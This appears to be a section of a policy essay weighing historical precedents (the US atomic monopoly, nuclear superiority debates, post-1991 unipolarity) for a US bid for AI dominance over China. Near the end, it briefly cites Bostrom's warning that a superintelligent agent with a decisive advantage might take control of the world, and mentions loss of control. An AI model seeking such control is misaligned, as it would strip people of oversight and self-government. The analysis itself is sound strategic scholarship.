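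Allies are unlikely to bomb an American data centre, but they could withhold chips, equipment or political support. The United States could reduce their objections by letting them inspect its safety work and help decide when to continue AI development, but it would then be less free to keep racing if China began to catch up.

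## Nuclear superiority as a precedent

The United States has already held the kind of lead that advocates of dominance want. From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, it was the only country with atomic bombs, and for more than a decade afterwards it had many more than the Soviet Union. Scholars still argue about what it gained from either advantage. A country with a monopoly need not fear nuclear retaliation, but one that merely has more weapons must decide how much retaliation it can risk.

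### A project that its rival copied

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Officials hid its cost from nearly all of Congress and asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. The only enemy attack known to have interrupted the work did so by accident, when a Japanese balloon bomb drifted across the Pacific in March 1945, hit a power line and briefly shut down a plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state.

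Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him the following month that the United States had an unusually powerful new weapon. He had little reason to sabotage the project, because the Americans were his allies and were supplying his army, and an attack on their plants would have endangered his spies there. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb. It could not save more because Soviet scientists were short of uranium, which spies could not supply. If China stole an AI model's weights, by contrast, it would have the finished product, though it would still need enough chips to run it.

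Several conditions that protected the American bomb project would be missing for AI.

| In the 1940s | For an American AI project today |
|---|---|
| War justified censorship and secret budgets | Companies sell their models and publish results in peacetime |
| The main future rival was an ally | The main rival is already a competitor |
| Soviet bombers could not reach the plants and return | China has long-range missiles and skilled hackers |
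| Hiroshima revealed the weapon's power in a day | AI may improve in many small steps |
| The rival had no nuclear weapons | China has a nuclear arsenal |

The lack of sabotage in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence that China would leave an American AI project alone. Soviet espionage is a better guide, because it succeeded even under wartime security. It also fits Karl Mueller's suggestion that China might prefer theft to sabotage.

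### What the monopoly won from Moscow

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet leaders easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

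The United States had some successes during its nuclear monopoly. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, though historians have found no trace of the ultimatum that Truman later claimed to have sent. Stalin ended the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without having fired on the aircraft supplying the city. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated.

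The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Holloway describes how an atomic air offensive became the main element of American plans for war with the Soviet Union. But in May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country, and the chiefs built that conclusion into their emergency war plan. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

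The United States had the only atomic bombs but nothing close to a strategic monopoly, because it took years to make enough of them to be decisive. The first owner of a superintelligence might face a similar delay.

### The argument for fighting before the lead ran out

The owner of a temporary monopoly may be tempted to use it before it ends. American planners considered this from the start. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of striking first at an enemy that seemed to threaten strategic air attack became widespread and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think their country never struck first.

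The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued more openly in the years after Hiroshima that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, the aim of the Baruch Plan. He reasoned that a war while only one side had the bomb would be terrible, but less so than a later war in which both did. He expected Stalin to give way, but said in a 1959 BBC interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Scholars disagree about whether he ever favoured war without an ultimatum.

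The debate continued after the first Soviet test because the United States was still far ahead. By June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that many American officials between 1949 and 1954 worried about losing this advantage, and that some took preventive war seriously. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech in favour of starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, which the State Department disowned. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for offering to destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

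Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war in NSC-68, an April 1950 strategy paper. They thought many Americans would find such a war morally repugnant, and they doubted that a first strike would make the Soviet Union surrender. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favorable moment, but his government formally rejected the idea around the end of 1954.

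The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one about two months after the agency made that estimate. A government that planned to use an AI monopoly just before it expired could make the same mistake.

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but this would not entirely reassure Chinese leaders. American restraint came partly from moral objections and partly from the belief that an attack would not win the war. If a superintelligence could easily disable an enemy, only the moral objections would remain.

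### Whether superior states win crises

When both sides can retaliate, a crisis resembles the auction that Fearon describes, and the side that tolerates more risk of nuclear war gets its way. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that superiority increases this tolerance because the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less if war comes.

The theory is easy to put in numbers. Let V be what a state gains by winning a crisis instead of backing down, D the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, and k the risk of war. The state does better to hold out when

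(1 − k)V > kD, that is, when k < V / (V + D).

Suppose both states value winning at 10, and war would mean a loss of 90 for the superior state and 190 for the inferior state. The superior state will then accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent and the inferior state only 5 percent, so the inferior state backs down first. But if the inferior state cares more about the issue and values winning at 25, it will accept a risk of almost 12 percent and prevail.

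Robert Jervis gave the standard reply in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979–80). He argued that under mutual assured destruction, the two values of D are practically equal however many extra warheads one side has, so only the stakes and each side's nerve can decide the outcome. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Charles Glaser makes a similar objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book. Kroenig counts the cities and people each side would lose, but Glaser thinks Kroenig does not overcome the established case that such differences matter little under mutual assured destruction.

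Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He divided them into pairs of opponents, which gave him 52 observations, and called a state superior if it had more nuclear weapons than its opponent. His book chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. His 2013 result held when he allowed for conventional military strength and for states choosing which crises to enter.

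### Objections to the crisis data

In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) object that the 20 crises alone do not support Kroenig, because the sides with nuclear superiority won about as often as their opponents. They think his result comes from how he counts.

Kroenig enters each pair twice, so the Cuban missile crisis counts as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat. Counting the same event twice can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the superior side won 13 crises out of 20. If superiority made no difference, a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time. Listing every crisis twice turns this into 26 wins out of 40 and lowers that probability to 4 percent, even though no more crises have been observed.

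Kroenig corrected for related observations by grouping them. Sechser and Fuhrmann found errors in the variable he used to group them. When they fixed these errors, his main result still held but was weaker.

Sechser and Fuhrmann have a stronger objection, which concerns allies. The United States had a larger arsenal than the Soviet Union in the 1961 Berlin crisis, yet by their account the Soviet Union won. Kroenig also compares the Soviet arsenal separately with the smaller British and French ones, so the crisis adds four observations in favour of his theory. But the United States had promised to defend both countries. When Sechser and Fuhrmann take alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappears.

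They also doubt that some of the cases involve coercion. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Kroenig counts this as an American victory because the Soviet government denounced the operation, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets and they conceded nothing.

*Survivability, Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, re-examines Kroenig's test and proposes survivability, rather than superiority, as the explanation. The difference matters for AI because a technology that could find the other side's submarines would affect survivability, while one that merely gave one side more weapons would not.

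### Counting threats instead of crises

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's study, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are unusually bad at helping a state compel another to change what it is doing. They give a fuller account in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

Nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city, but they cannot capture it or rescue a hostage. Using them would also have severe consequences, such as international isolation and new hostile alliances. A state might accept those consequences to survive, but a state making a demand is rarely fighting for survival, so its target can assume that its nuclear threat is a bluff.

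To test this, they examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the cases include 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force.

| Measure | Challenger with nuclear weapons or a nuclear monopoly | Other challengers |
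|---|---|---|
| Success, nuclear and nonnuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Success, with and without a nuclear monopoly over the target | 16% | 33% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against a nonnuclear target | 24% | 40% |
| Made a show of force, nuclear and nonnuclear challengers | 78% | 74% |

After accounting for other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann find no statistically significant difference between nuclear and nonnuclear challengers, so these figures do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The 20 percent is also imprecise, because only ten of the 49 threats by nuclear challengers succeeded. If the 49 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 34 percent.

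American threats did not free the crew of the *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, though neither country had nuclear weapons and both would have lost little by giving up the captives. In 1990 Iraq ignored an ultimatum to leave Kuwait, so that threat counts as a failure even though the coalition won the war. The coalition's technological lead, which impresses Aschenbrenner, did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave without a fight, and a country with a large AI lead might also have to fight for what it wanted.

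Sechser and Fuhrmann's data exclude demands between states already at war, such as the demand for Japan's surrender in August 1945. They also include only four failed threats against nuclear-armed targets, three by the Soviet Union against China and one by India against Pakistan. The results are therefore better evidence about nuclear states facing weaker opponents than about rivals such as the United States and China.

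### Replies to the threat data

According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig called some of their results "bizarre" because neither conventional strength nor the stakes predicted which threats worked. They answer that he found the same in his own data, and that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as a reputation for standing firm.

Beardsley and Asal (2009) found evidence that a nuclear monopoly also helps. In crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear states were more likely to prevail when their opponents had no nuclear weapons. But they used the same dataset as Kroenig, and in *Standoffs* Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the crises in that dataset involve no coercive threat. The dataset also counts military victories as successes. A nuclear state may therefore win more often against weaker countries without its threats being any more persuasive.

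Success rates can also hide an advantage, because powerful states may demand more. Suppose a strong state demands 80 percent of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 20 percent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong state gains an average of 40 percent of the territory and the weak one 10 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann check whether nuclear states made demands with higher stakes, and find that 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. This suggests that nuclear states did not choose higher stakes, but it does not measure how much territory they demanded.

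Kyle Beardsley raises two further doubts in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. Ambitious states and those in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so they may face harder opponents. Some findings may depend on which state counts as the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet Union moved first by sending the missiles, but the United States then demanded their removal.

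Both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. The United States had seven or eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. But Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and in 1982 six of his former advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been critical. Trachtenberg concluded in 1985 that it had influenced the Soviet side more than the American one. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines four crises that advocates of superiority cite, this one and those of 1969, 1973 and 1999, and argues that the advocates have read the records selectively. In 1969, China agreed to border talks after minor fighting with the Soviet Union, so Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet demand as a failure under their main rule but a success under a looser one. Their overall result is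 the same under both rules.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises work in different ways, so studies reach different answers depending on which crises they include. Superiority might matter when a state has a real incentive to use nuclear weapons first and can control what follows, but not when the main danger is an accident.

Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps neglect the way states choose their crises. A state that can see it is outmatched will usually avoid a confrontation. The states that do enter crises are therefore fairly evenly matched, and we can learn little about the value of an advantage by counting who wins. The effect of an advantage should be visible when a crisis surprises the target, which then has no chance to stay out. In an earlier draft, *Compelling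 with the Bomb* (2024), they found that 30 percent of nuclear threats succeeded, and they expected a large advantage to help in surprise crises.

### Counterforce

Jervis's argument holds only if retaliation is assured. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press questioned whether it is in "The End of MAD?" (2006), calculating that an American surprise attack had a good chance of destroying Russia's entire long-range nuclear force. In 2017 they argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals in general easier to destroy. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce.

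Critics doubted that Russia would be caught so unprepared. A first strike also leaves little room for error. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 percent chance for each target, that would rise to 82 percent. Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States could not deny China the ability to retaliate, and that trying to do so would make crises more dangerous.

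*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes research finding that states have constantly sought to escape their rivals' deterrents, contrary to the prediction that they would stop caring about the nuclear balance. Washington is still debating the value of nuclear superiority. In October 2023 a congressional commission recommended a large nuclear build-up in response to Russia and China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) replied that superiority had often failed to bring the benefits its advocates promised.

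This record supports one of MAIM's assumptions. Even if AI could not neutralize a nuclear deterrent, American officials would probably try to use it to do so, and Chinese officials would have reason to expect them to.

### Which precedent fits AI

If superintelligence let its owner prevent retaliation, the American atomic monopoly would be the closer precedent. Nick Bostrom draws this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he asks whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it to take control of the world. The United States did not, but he warns that the reasons humans show restraint might not apply to an artificial agent. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention Bertrand Russell's call for preventive strikes. The comparison probably understates the danger to China, since the monopoly never gave the United States an easy way to defeat the Soviet Union.

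If nuclear deterrents survived, the dispute over nuclear superiority would apply to AI. Fearon comes closest to making this connection in the AI literature. Pimpale's warning about a first strike belongs to the counterforce debate. The works described here by Kroenig, Jervis, and Sechser and Fuhrmann are about nuclear weapons, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation. An advocate of dominance could cite Kroenig, but even he finds only that superiority brings better results in crises, which is much less than a strategic monopoly.

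Sechser and Fuhrmann's pessimism about nuclear threats may not apply to AI either. They think these threats fail because nuclear weapons cannot seize anything and using them would do the attacker too much harm. AI-guided drones might be able to seize territory, and hackers could shut down one port at a time, so threats to use them might be easier to believe. The United States could then gain real bargaining power from an AI lead even if all of China's missiles still worked.

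The effects of an American lead would also depend on how suddenly it appeared. By Downes and Glaser's reasoning, if the gap widened over several years, China could avoid disputes it expected to lose, and American superiority would produce few visible victories. If the lead appeared suddenly during a crisis over Taiwan, China would have no chance to avoid the dispute. But the United States would then have to prove that its new abilities were real, and China might not believe it until the United States had used them.

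## Unipolar stability as a precedent

The United States had a strong rival even when it alone had atomic bombs. It became the only great power when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Political scientists call a system unipolar when one state is far stronger than any other. Some of them argue that unipolarity keeps the peace, and an advocate of dominance could take this as evidence that the world would be safe under a large American lead in AI.

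Dario Amodei comes closest to using the precedent. His hope for an "eternal 1991" refers to the end of the Cold War, and he links it to Francis Fukuyama's argument at the time that liberal democracy had won the contest of ideas. Leopold Aschenbrenner also draws on 1991, but he uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do on a battlefield. Neither builds his case on the academic debate about unipolarity. That debate concerned economies and armed forces, so applying it to a bid for an AI monopoly is an extrapolation.

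### Why a large lead might keep the peace

Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, at a time when most scholars expected it to be brief. His first premise is the size of the American lead. He compared the economies, military strength and technology of leading states across modern history, and found that no earlier one had been as far ahead in all three at once as the United States. Victorian Britain, for instance, had the strongest navy but a small army.

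America's lead had grown in the 1990s partly because other countries did badly. Its economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, compared with 15 percent for the European Union and 9 percent for Japan (Ikenberry, 2002, *America Unrivaled*). Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, expected the United States to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

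The next premise is that no state fights for world leadership without some hope of winning it. If the leading state is far enough ahead, the rivalry behind the worst wars of the past disappears. Wohlforth summarised how this happened as "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone," a line quoted in Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), which criticises this argument.

Weaker states could in principle balance against the leader by arming or forming alliances until they match its strength, but Wohlforth thought this would cost them too much. Monteiro puts the American share of world military spending at close to half. American allies accounted for much of the rest, so a coalition would have needed them to match the United States. Each member would also prefer the others to pay. A country that arms to catch up with a distant United States will usually alarm its neighbours first. Most states therefore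 prefer to go along with the leader.

The last premise is that the leader keeps order among the others. Once it takes sides in a quarrel, there is little doubt that its side will win, so regional powers have less reason to start one. But a large lead does not guarantee that the leader will keep order. Wohlforth thought the main threat to the system was that the United States would disengage.

### Whether rivals catch up

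In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable of all international systems, for two reasons. Dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if they behave with restraint, other states worry about their future behavior, so they arm or look for allies, as Europeans did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz admitted that he could not tell from his theory when the balance would return, which makes his prediction almost impossible to refute. Wohlforth agreed with it in part, since he also expected a balance to return, but much later.

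Christopher Layne later recalled that he and Waltz had predicted a quick return to several great powers. His *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) argued that the lack of a new great power did not show that no state was trying to balance against the United States. States could practise "leash-slipping", building enough strength to act without American permission but not preparing to fight the United States.

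Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), examined the forces that might hold the United States back, including military balancing, economic interdependence and the need for legitimacy, and found all of them weak. In a later article, they conceded that China was in a class by itself and that the idea of unipolarity was too crude to measure its rise. They still thought the United States would be the only country capable of being a superpower for a long time.

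Others think unipolarity is already over. Lind (2024) argues that China's rise has produced a world with two great powers. Joshua Shifrinson takes a similar view in a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth on the Cato Institute's website. He writes that a great power needs large quantities of "good enough" technology, and points out that the Soviet Union counted as America's equal throughout the Cold War even though its technology overall never came close. America's lead in military spending does seem to have shrunk. The Ideas Letter's *Is the United States in Decline?* puts American defence spending above that of the next eight countries combined, and at more than twice China's.

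Shifrinson's point is a problem for dominance strategies that stop short of a monopoly. If China can remain a great power by using large quantities of somewhat worse AI, an American lead on AI benchmarks will not restore the unipolarity of the 1990s. The lead would have to give the United States a much larger economy and stronger armed forces, as Aschenbrenner expects. Until it did, the United States and China would be in the kind of contest for leadership that Wohlforth says unipolarity removes.

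### How often the United States went to war

Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but thinks unipolarity makes other wars more likely. Between 1990 and 2011, the United States fought four wars against other states (over Kuwait and Kosovo, and in Afghanistan and Iraq) and was at war in 13 of the 22 years. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but include more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

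The table gives Monteiro's figures for three periods. A great-power year is one year of one great power's existence. The last column divides the length of each period by the number of wars and is not Monteiro's.

| Period | Great-power years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Average time per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 33 | 3.9 years |
| Two great powers, 1946–89 | 16% | 3 | 14.7 years |
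| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

Monteiro's explanation is that a small country threatened by the United States no longer has another great power to turn to. During the Cold War it could ask Moscow for help. After the Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A government in that position has to protect itself, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the United States has reason to attack before that government gets them. Each such war also gives other governments a reason to seek nuclear weapons faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea had nuclear weapons.

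Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, conceded that his 1999 argument barely addressed wars with weaker states and did not fully explain why major powers stayed at peace. But he called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He preferred measures such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence, by which he considered the unipolar period the most peaceful ever. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thought the period had been more peaceful than theorists predicted, and criticised Monteiro for neglecting domestic politics in the countries the United States fought.

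Wohlforth is right about the measure. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of the 13 years at war, and the 59 percent figure covers a single country, while the 18 percent figure is an average over about six. In calendar time, wars involving a great power were somewhat rarer under unipolarity than under multipolarity. But they were nearly three times as frequent as during the Cold War, so a weaker form of Monteiro's claim holds.

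Their disagreement matters less to the dispute over AI than it seems, because they describe different dangers. If an American bid succeeded and unipolarity worked as Wohlforth says, war with China would become very unlikely. But the United States would still have to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner's plan for nonproliferation requires. Governments that distrusted the United States would have the same reason to build one in secret that Iraq and North Korea had to seek the bomb. A small country needs years to enrich uranium but might steal an AI model in a day, so the United States could face many confrontations with such governments.

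### Power without a check

Waltz also worried about how the United States would use its freedom. Its founders had warned against unchecked power at home, and Waltz asked whether it was any less dangerous between countries. He thought that when a state faces no serious threat, domestic pressures decide its foreign policy. His example was the expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance, into Eastern Europe. He considered it a mistake and attributed it partly to President Clinton's need for votes and to lobbying by arms companies.

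Iraq is a clearer case. China, France and Russia opposed United Nations approval for the 2003 invasion, but according to Monteiro, no major power did much to stop it once the United States had decided to go ahead. The Americans were wrong about Iraq's weapons programmes, and no other country was strong enough to make them wait and check.

Some restraint came from inside the United States, because Americans paid for the wars and some died in them. Monteiro expects the accumulating costs to create opposition to further wars, and Wohlforth hoped that an "Iraq syndrome" would make Washington more careful, as the Korean and Vietnam wars had. AI could weaken this restraint, because a government that could fight with robots and pay for them from an automated economy would need much less from its citizens. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with this kind of independence, but it would also make an elected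 president harder to stop.

### Rivals that kept their deterrents

In Monteiro's theory, a major power is a state that can deter even the leader, which includes every nuclear-armed country. Major powers can safely accommodate the leader because their survival does not depend on its goodwill. In the 1990s Russia was declining and China was rising, but both were much weaker than the United States, and neither had to fear an American invasion. Monteiro therefore expects the leader to fight its wars against countries like Iraq and Serbia, which cannot deter it.

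In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that nuclear weapons make it possible for American preponderance to last, but only if the United States stays militarily engaged and accommodates China's economic growth. Export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI are hard to reconcile with the second condition, especially if AI becomes as important to the economy as advocates of dominance expect.

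A strategic monopoly would remove the deterrents that made accommodation safe. Monteiro briefly considers a leader that could disarm every other state in a first strike. He thinks it might become a hegemon, able to control other states' behavior, in which case his theory would no longer apply. China would be in roughly the position of Iraq in 2003. Such a world might be very peaceful, because nobody could resist, but the years after 1991 provide no evidence about it.

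Advocates of dominance have one good piece of evidence that a rival can lose a reliable deterrent without lashing out. If Lieber and Press were right in 2006 that an American first strike would probably succeed, Russia's deterrent was unreliable for some years, and this did not lead Russia to attack anyone. But Russian leaders may not have believed the calculation. Much of the weakness also came from the decay of their own forces, which they could repair and later did. China might not have time to repair its deterrent if a superintelligence made it useless within months.

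### The danger of getting there

The United States became the only superpower without having to defeat a rival, because the Soviet Union collapsed as its economy failed and its republics left. A government can therefore agree with everything Wohlforth wrote about life under unipolarity and still think unipolarity too dangerous to bring about on purpose.

The Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, accepted the loss of its position almost without violence abroad, although the logic of preventive war might have led it to fight while it still could. This is perhaps the most encouraging precedent for an American bid. But attacking the United States would not have saved the Soviet economy, and the Soviet arsenal still protected the country from invasion. In a race to superintelligence, much of China's decline would come from American data centres, which it could attack, and falling behind could also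 cost China its nuclear deterrent.

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the danger of the transition against the later peace. Suppose the annual chance of a war between great powers is 1 percent today, 10 percent while one state is trying to gain dominance, and 0.1 percent once it has succeeded.

| Case | Chance of a great-power war within 50 years |
|---|---|
| No bid | 39% |
| The transition takes 3 years | 30% |
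| The transition takes 5 years | 44% |
| It takes 3 years at 20 percent a year | 51% |
| It takes 3 years, and half of all bids fail | 42% |
| It takes 3 years, and dominance then lasts 20 | 46% |
| It takes 1 year at 20 percent | 24% |

In the second row, the bid reduces the risk even though each year of the transition is a hundred times as dangerous as a year of the peace that follows. This advantage disappears if the transition takes two years longer, if the bid is as likely to fail as to succeed, or if rivals catch up after 20 years, as Waltz would expect. Whether unipolarity is worth the danger of getting there therefore depends partly on how long it lasts. These estimates don't include loss of control, and a peaceful tyranny counts as a success in them.

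An advocate of dominance can cite the last row to repeat the speed reply, adding the promise of a long peace. If the American lead is overwhelming and arrives quickly, rivals have little time to act, and decades of peace may justify even a dangerous year. With these numbers, a one-year transition is better than no bid unless the chance of war during that year is above about 36 percent. A slow race between equals would be the worst choice, because it would prolong the period in which each side fears the other's success.

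MAIM's proponents would object that shortening the transition may make each year of it more dangerous, because China has the most reason to attack a project that promises a sudden and overwhelming lead. The transition also begins earlier than the table suggests. For China, it starts when its leaders first expect a bid to succeed, which could be while the United States is still building data centres and gathering chips.
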